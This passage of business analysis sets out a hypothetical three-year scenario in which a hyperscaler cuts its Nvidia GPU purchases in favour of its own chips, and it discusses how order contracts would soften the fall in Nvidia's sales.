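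| 2 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | +43% |
| 3 | 2,000 | 1,600 | 400 | –60% |

In year two Nvidia's share of this hyperscaler's purchases falls from 70% to 50%, but Nvidia's sales rise to a record. In year three the hyperscaler behaves as Apple did, and every chip of its own replaces one from Nvidia. It can switch much faster than a company just starting, because it has spent the previous two years testing its chips and adapting its software to them.

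Order contracts, such as Amazon's for two million Nvidia GPUs, would soften the fall. But hyperscalers also have contracts for their own chips, which cost them less. A customer that had to cut orders would have a good reason to ask Nvidia for a delay first.
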